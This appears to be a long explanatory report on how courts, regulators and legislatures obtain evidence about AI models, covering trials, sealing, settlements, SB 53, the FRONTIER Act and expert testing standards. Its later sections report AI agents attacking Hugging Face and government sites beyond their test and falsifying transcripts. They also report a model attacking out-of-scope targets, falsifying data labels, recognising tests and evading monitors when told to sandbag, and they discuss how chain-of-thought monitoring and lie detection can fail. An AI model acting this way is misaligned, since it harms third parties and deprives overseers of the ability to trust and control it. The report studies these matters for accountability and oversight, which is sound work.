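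Cross-examination lets the other side compare a witness's memory with older documents. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly did this to Musk. But a striking document may prove little. For example, a text exchange from the days after the board fired Altman inspired many memes but is not evidence about any model. In it, Altman asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad," and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

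On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Murati was right. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

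### From private files to public exhibits

The public has no general right to read what the parties exchange in discovery. The parties send documents to each other, not to the court, and often under a protective order. A document usually becomes public only if someone files it with the court or shows it at trial. For example, the recording of Murati's deposition was private until Musk's lawyers played it to the jury.

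American courts presume that the public may read what the parties file. In the federal courts of California and other western states, a company that wants to seal an exhibit closely connected to the merits must give "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts. To seal an exhibit in a routine discovery dispute, it needs only "good cause", a lower standard. A real trade secret can meet either standard, but embarrassment isn't enough for either.

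In January 2025, Meta tried to black out much of the material about LibGen. Judge Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to "avoid negative publicity", not to protect business secrets from competitors. He pointed to a Meta employee's warning that news coverage of the company's use of pirated books could weaken its position with regulators.

A judge can also reveal part of a sealed document by quoting it. Brockman's journal was under seal when Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her January 2026 ruling. Within days, newly unsealed filings included more passages from the journal and Brockman's deposition about them, according to *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026).

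### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied the presumption that court records are public to ChatGPT conversations. The case concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but she opened another. Altman later apologized for the company's failure to tell the police about the first account.

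OpenAI wanted to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out the company's three legal arguments and Judge Corley's answers.

- OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for the material to be sealed.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference "vague" and noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. The provincial government opposed sealing.
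- It cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT.

A leak also weakened OpenAI's case for secrecy in court. Corley considered a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. The magazine *Mother Jones* had described some of them that autumn, using unnamed sources.

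The judge allowed only the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which cover conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT allegedly responded to violent sexual prompts from a user who said she was a minor. She set the release for 8 December and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing the weapons material.

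This division is sensible, but it may keep some of the most important evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards from the public. People will be able to read how ChatGPT answered a troubled user, but the weapons advice may remain visible only to the court and the parties. The conversations also can't show which OpenAI employees read them, or why the company didn't call the police.

### What a settlement can bury

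Two days before the trial, Musk contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement, but Brockman rebuffed him, according to The Ringer (2026). If they had settled, the jury would not have heard Murati's account of the safety board, and the recording might have stayed in the lawyers' files.

A settlement usually ends the case without a finding on who was right. The parties can agree to keep its terms confidential, and a protective order may require them to return or destroy each other's documents. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including a 14-year-old's suicide. The court filings did not include the terms.

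Even another party to the same lawsuit may not know the terms of a settlement. After Musk's SpaceXAI settled its antitrust claims against Apple over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, OpenAI, still a defendant, filed an emergency motion to see the details. OpenAI argued that the terms might undermine the remaining claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

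Class action settlements are more open because a judge must approve them. The terms of Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* are therefore public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement also canceled a trial about how Anthropic had acquired those files. The public knows as much as it does because Judge Alsup had published his findings before the two sides settled.

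A settlement doesn't automatically seal documents that are already in the court file, and a journalist can ask the judge to unseal any that are sealed. Documents that nobody filed are much harder to get. Some states limit secrecy when public safety is at stake. Florida, which is suing OpenAI, bars its courts from concealing information about a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. A plaintiff there would still have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a public hazard.

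## What can regulators and legislatures compel?

A private settlement doesn't stop a regulator from demanding the same documents. But officials' powers vary widely, and some of the best-publicized demands on AI developers have had no legal force.

| Who may ask | For what | Penalty for refusing | Use on leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigating a company | Documents, written answers, testimony | Court order, then contempt | OpenAI, 2023 |
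| FTC, studying an industry | Reports on business practices | Daily fines, court order | Seven chatbot companies, 2025 |
| State attorneys general | Documents, written answers, testimony | Court order, with other penalties varying by state | xAI, 2026 |
| Members of Congress, by letter | Anything | None | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Congressional committees, by subpoena | Documents, testimony | Prosecution for contempt, up to a year in jail | None known over the Hugging Face incident |
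| California, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| European data protection authorities | Information, access to data, premises and equipment | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | ChatGPT and Grok |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documentation, information, access to the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

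### The FTC and the states

When the FTC suspects a company of unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. In July 2023, The Washington Post published a leaked 20-page demand to OpenAI. The agency asked how OpenAI trained and tested its models, how it handled false statements about real people, and what had caused a security failure that March. OpenAI's answers have not been made public.

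Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report on their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, its staff published a report on the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The report is useful evidence about the deals but not about how any model behaves.

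In September 2025, the FTC issued orders that dealt more directly with the models, requiring Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency doesn't appear to have published findings from these orders or from the 2023 demand.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. In August 2025, Texas sent demands to Meta and Character.AI about chatbots it suspected of posing as mental health services. California began investigating xAI in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real women and children.

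### Privacy law and Grok in Europe

European data protection authorities can investigate a model because developers train on personal data and chatbots produce statements about real people. In March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and brought it back with new privacy notices and an age check.

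In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis and had not told the regulator about the March 2023 security failure. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had changed the product within a month of the emergency order, but the Garante took 21 months to reach its findings, which now can't be cited as settled fact.

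Ireland's Data Protection Commission also got quick results without a finding. In August 2024, it asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected that summer, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

Many more authorities investigated the sexualized images. In January and February 2026, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the Irish and British data protection authorities began inquiries, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office. X restricted the editing of images of real people in mid-January, before any of these investigations had concluded.

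Each authority could examine only what its own law covered. The British regulator Ofcom could investigate X as a place where people shared the images, but it said in February that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

### Access under the EU AI Act

The AI Act avoids this problem by regulating general-purpose models directly. Developers have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

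Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when that information isn't enough, or when the office is investigating EU-wide risks from the most capable models. The office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

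The article doesn't mention weights. "Technical means" is broad enough to include them, but a developer could argue that supervised tests on its own machines would suffice.

Article 101 sets fines for refusing to answer and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, enough to deter refusal. The public may still learn little from an evaluation, because officials must protect trade secrets and source code.

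### Congress writes to OpenAI

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted a series of congressional requests. Rozen reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (2026) that Altman said on 29 July he was meeting senators. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

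Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for much more. His 10 August letter to OpenAI contained 23 questions and asked the company to release its logs of the incident publicly (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He also organized a letter to Anthropic about break-ins by its own agents, and 51 House Democrats signed the two letters, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

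OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It did not release the logs, but referred to its own presentation and blog post, the METR and Redwood Research investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. Two days after the reply, Casar (2026) called it "insufficient".

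Casar listed nine questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. He set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had not released its logs either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

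OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish raw logs, since they could contain attack methods and stolen credentials. That reason doesn't explain why it couldn't give a count of earlier incidents. The question was reasonable, since Goyal and colleagues also mention a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents, which the company addressed publicly in September.

A committee could have received the logs confidentially, but Casar couldn't issue a subpoena without a committee's authority, and Republicans controlled the committees in both chambers. Senator Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, had the same difficulty. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and when it had learned that its agents were using public websites to coordinate. He wanted answers by 24 September.

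Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had more leverage as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he opened an investigation, complaining that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report. He sent the company 16 questions and a broad request for documents, and set a deadline of 1 October.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the day before the deadline. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. The senators therefore got some of their best evidence from METR, which had seen the records on OpenAI's terms.

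Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal appears to have published a reply from OpenAI, and there is no sign that a subpoena followed. Even a subpoena can be slow to enforce, because if a witness defies it, the full House or Senate normally has to vote to refer the matter for prosecution, and the Justice Department then decides whether to bring a case.

A private plaintiff might get the logs first. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction instead of money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case survives, the group can use discovery to request the logs.

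### Why SB 53 reportedly did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Goyal and colleagues, citing the news site Mission Local, say the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting.

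The table compares the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, with the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress.

| Type of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them | Only if it causes death or injury | No harm required |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Yes | Yes |
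| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | No harm required |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Same conditions |

Both define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could reasonably rule out the first three categories under SB 53.

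The deception category is less clear. Some agents falsified their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI's best argument would be that the falsification did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it. California's attorney general could answer that agents able to hide a real cyberattack from their developer do increase that risk. But the developer judges first whether to report an incident, and the state may never learn of one that goes unreported.

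A report would not have become public automatically either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymous, aggregated information, and its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that it does not set particular standards for the public disclosures. The law also does not give the state power to inspect a model or search its logs.

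Employees who assess safety risks have some protection if they report a danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators have no such protection from retaliation. A developer could therefore stop hiring an evaluator that reported a danger.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. The bill was still a proposal when Goyal and colleagues discussed it in late November.

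Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. By Casar's account, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but if the phrase covered either episode, or the agents' posts on an internal server in May, the rule could have alerted the government before the attack.

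The bill would also require two levels of outside review. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use, and report at least every six months.

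Both kinds of reviewer would have a right to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. The developer could still insist on confidentiality and security measures, such as requiring annual auditors to read material on its premises. A licensed verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access. The government could order an extra assessment after an incident. Refusing the verifier access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

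Under these rules, OpenAI could not have limited an official verifier to seven questions and a few weeks of records if the verifier reasonably needed more. Access to the main model is less certain. The bill's audit and verification provisions require developers to keep reports and supporting material, but not every model or log that a later investigator might want.

The developer would publish a redacted version of each report. Federal officials could obtain the full text of the verifier's reports and the supporting material, and could challenge excessive redactions. The bill is inconsistent about the annual audit. One clause gives officials access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. The verifier's reports and supporting material would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests, so journalists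 would mostly rely on the public versions.

The bill that would create the new federal rules would also weaken state ones by banning overlapping state requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the ban is aimed at.

### The arguments over compulsory access

Blumenthal argues that the limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood show the need for mandatory audits. A legal right to records would also help with incidents that outsiders haven't heard about. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many of them, and invited investigators and journalists can't look into an incident they don't know about.

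Arguments about whether China would restrain its own AI have little bearing on access to evidence. An investigator can read logs after an incident without delaying the next model, though a mandatory test before release could cause delay. Opponents of stricter rules often point to China. Liu reports that Senator Joni Ernst predicted China would not pause if the United States did, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government so strict about the internet would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked.

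A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would require such a test, run by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Finding enough capable testers is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers another proposal, in which a federal agency would evaluate models but developers could release them if the agency missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would then provide little protection. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

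The FRONTIER Act would rely on that private industry, and each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its license if a model it approved proves unsafe. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes one reason to be careful.

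A regulator doesn't always need full access to a model. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor measuring unfairness between groups benefited more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access to the model. Seeing internal activity helped the auditor detect lies by four open language models, but a single layer provided most of the gain. These were controlled tests with known answers, so they can't determine what access a real investigation needs. But they suggest that a regulator should first decide what it wants to find out, then demand the access that question requires.

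Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would then have to pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Victims would need fewer internal documents, but they would still have to show whose agent did the damage. The developer's logs may be the only proof of that.

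## When is a test of a closed model reliable enough for a court?

Logs show what a chatbot told its users, but someone usually has to test the chatbot to find out how it responds to a particular kind of request. Suppose parents sue a chatbot company in federal court after their daughter develops an eating disorder. Their expert sends the chatbot 500 messages in which a user says she is 15 and asks how to hide a crash diet from her family. The chatbot gives usable advice in 60 of its replies. The expert wants to tell the jury that the chatbot helps teenagers hide eating disorders 12% of the time, and the judge has to decide whether to allow this testimony.

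### What Rule 702 requires

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side calling a qualified expert must show that four conditions are more likely than not to hold. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), they are that

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact,
- the testimony has a basis in "sufficient facts or data",
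- it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Judges often assess a method using a checklist from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. It covers whether anyone can test the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges also ask whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. They can exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

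According to the official notes on the rule, expert testimony must be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. Judges exclude experts only in exceptional cases, and lawyers usually challenge weak testimony through cross-examination.

The current wording dates from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* describes two problems that led to it. Forensic experts were stating conclusions with more certainty than their methods supported, and some courts were ignoring the conditions about data and application. The parents' expert also risks overstating, because the data cover only 60 replies and "12% of the time" is a claim about conversations the expert has never seen.

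### From 500 replies to a rate

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. If the expert had drawn 500 different messages at random from some larger collection, the true rate for that collection would probably be between 9% and 15%. But suppose the expert wrote 50 questions and sent each one ten times. Like OpenAI's 68,000 replies about 710 works, these 500 replies are not independent. The equivalent number of independent replies is

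n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of replies, m is the number of times the expert sent each question, and r measures how alike the replies to one question are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 500 replies are worth about 91 independent ones, and the range widens to between 5% and 19%. The best check is to use many different questions, repeat each a few times, and calculate the range in a way that allows for both.

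Someone also has to decide which replies count as harmful, and auditors increasingly give this job to another AI model. The expert should check a random sample of that model's decisions by hand. Suppose the model flags 60 of 500 replies, or 12%, and the check shows that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and misses 20% of harmful ones. If p is the true share of harmful replies, the model will flag 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) of all replies. Setting this equal to 12% gives a p of about 9%, or about 47 harmful replies instead of 60.

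The expert's settings may also differ from the daughter's. A programming interface can bypass the consumer product's system prompt, filters and age checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much one setting can matter. OpenAI tested each model on office tasks with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. The policy, which is on by default for users, reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. A test without it would have greatly overestimated the risk to ordinary users. The best check is to use the same product, account type and age setting as the daughter, and to record all three.

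If the company has updated or retired the version the daughter used but kept a copy, the expert could replay some of her logged messages on it and see whether the replies resemble the ones she received. If no copy survives, the expert can test the versions released just before and after it. If both give the same bad advice, the missing version probably did too. However, a fault introduced in that version and fixed in the next would not show up in either test.

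### Must a party reveal the prompts that failed?

The 12% figure would mean little if the expert had tried 5,000 other messages and thrown away the harmless replies. The best safeguard is to choose all the messages before seeing any replies, take them from a source that reflects real use, such as a random sample of user logs, and keep every result. Developers' test results also depend on which prompts they choose. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average use.

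In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, lawyers for a group of authors tested ChatGPT before suing and attached its summaries of the authors' books to the complaint as evidence of copying. OpenAI asked for the account information and all the prompts and outputs from the tests. The authors agreed to provide the prompts and outputs behind the examples in the complaint, but not the unsuccessful ones (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered them to hand over the rest, reasoning that OpenAI needed the negative results to scrutinize the positive ones.

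In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that part of the order. American law protects "work product", material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The other side can get factual work product if it shows substantial need, but a lawyer's opinions and strategy have almost complete protection. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) quotes her reasoning that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" the tool.

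The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* at first got the same protection. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 2025). But the publishers also wanted to argue that Claude's guardrails didn't work, because their investigators had obtained song lyrics after Anthropic put the guardrails in place. Van Keulen held that the publishers gave up part of the protection by making this argument.

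ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports that she ordered the publishers that autumn to say how many of a set of 15,000 prompts and replies were theirs, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. In December she ruled that Anthropic could have all the prompts, "negative as well as positive", that investigators and client witnesses had used since the suit began, including any that lawyers had drafted for them. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026), the lawyers' own prompts and the prompts from before the suit stayed protected. The publishers still had to disclose the total number of prompts their investigators had used before and after the suit began.

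This is a sensible compromise. One example is enough to show that Claude can reproduce a song, but nobody can assess a claim that the guardrails are ineffective without knowing how many attempts failed. The total number of attempts reveals very little about the lawyers' strategy. In the parents' case, *Tremblay* would offer less protection because Rule 26 generally requires experts hired to testify to disclose the facts and data they considered.

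People who test a chatbot before they hire a lawyer have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 criminal case, Judge Jed Rakoff held that documents a defendant had created with an AI tool on his own initiative were neither work product nor privileged, even though he later sent them to his lawyers. Under the tool's terms, what he submitted was not confidential.

### Answers prepared for auditors

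A developer could also recognize an auditor's account and give it better answers than the public gets. Volkswagen similarly designed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars on the road. Auditors can run an equivalent check on a chatbot by sending the same messages from ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the lawsuit and comparing the replies statistically. User logs obtained in discovery can provide a second comparison.

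Access to a model's internal activity can also help. For their three simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the number of queries it could make, its size (to represent computing power), and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence and then its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

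| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Is this the model's real answer, or its answer to a different query? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| More queries | Reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Raised the score by 0.17 without internal layers, or 0.06 with them |
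| More computing power | Reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helped | Raised the score by at most 0.035 with the most data |
| More access | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First layer added 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less |

On the two detection tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor can estimate unfairness between groups without internal access because it is the difference between two averages of the model's answers.

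Manipulated answers were harder to detect. The simulated developer replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a similar one, for which the model had given the opposite result with about the same confidence. A yes or no alone doesn't reveal the substitution, and a probe with access only to those answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer still carried information about which query the model had processed.

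To test lie detection, the researchers used models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. An expert who used such a detector in court would need to validate it on the kind of lie alleged in the case, because a high score on another kind would not show a "reliable application" under Rule 702.

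The small classifiers are poor substitutes for a frontier model. Each takes five numbers as input and has fewer than a thousand weights. For the fairness audit, the researchers could train their probe on 1,155 similar models whose true unfairness they knew, but no outsider has a thousand versions of Claude whose unfairness is known. A chatbot's reply is much longer than a yes or no, so a reply that belonged to another question would often look out of place. The reason that averages need more queries than access should also hold for larger models, but the effects may differ in size. The lie detection results are more relevant because they come from language models, though these are much smaller than the leading closed ones.

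In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access more directly by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model from outside failed. This is good evidence that outside testing can miss something important, but four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

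### When the model recognizes a test

Even if the developer is honest, a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize a test, without implying that the model is conscious.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, scoring above 0.7 at each model's best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models were better at recognizing tests. These results alone don't show that a model behaves better under test, because it could register a difference in style without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats recognizing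 a test and changing behavior as separate questions. It also found that the internal signal persisted when the prompts were rewritten, which makes style a less likely explanation.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo discounted the low rates because it had only three days with a near-final version and because Astra often showed awareness of being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples.

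A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make bad results less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know whether this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, those 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. A developer could make the same argument about almost any harmful test result, so a court should ask for evidence that recognizing the test changed the model's behavior.

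The best available check is to replay real conversations. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each regenerate the last step of every conversation. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had expressed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the difference, although a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

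In the parents' case, an expert could replay anonymized conversations with teenagers, but only if the company supplied the logs and ran the right version of the chatbot. Without that help, the expert could write two sets of messages about the same diets, one that reads like a questionnaire and another with the misspellings and digressions of real teenagers. If the chatbot gives harmful advice about equally often in response to both sets, it is less plausible that the result came from the chatbot recognizing a test.

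### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's researchers used the agents' written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, to work out why the agents joined the Hugging Face attack. An outsider can rarely do this with a closed model because the service usually shows only a summary of the reasoning, though the developer has the full text.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning leaves out some of what the model computed. To produce each word, the model passes numbers through many layers, and only the chosen word appears in the text. The written reasoning often affects the answer, because written words influence later ones. But a model can also write a plausible justification for an answer it reached for another reason.

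To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers can change one thing in the prompt. For example, they might add that the user's professor favors option C. If the model then chooses C more often but its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning has left out the effect of the professor's opinion. OpenAI found this pattern in Astra on health questions that tested the effect of a patient's opinion. Changing the prompt shifted the answers, but the written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

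OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra writes shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and can do more without writing any. It also has more control over what it writes. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

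When OpenAI told Astra to perform badly without being caught, Astra could get past monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In sabotage tests, OpenAI set a monitor to flag anything suspicious in Astra's reasoning or actions, and it caught nearly every attempt. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

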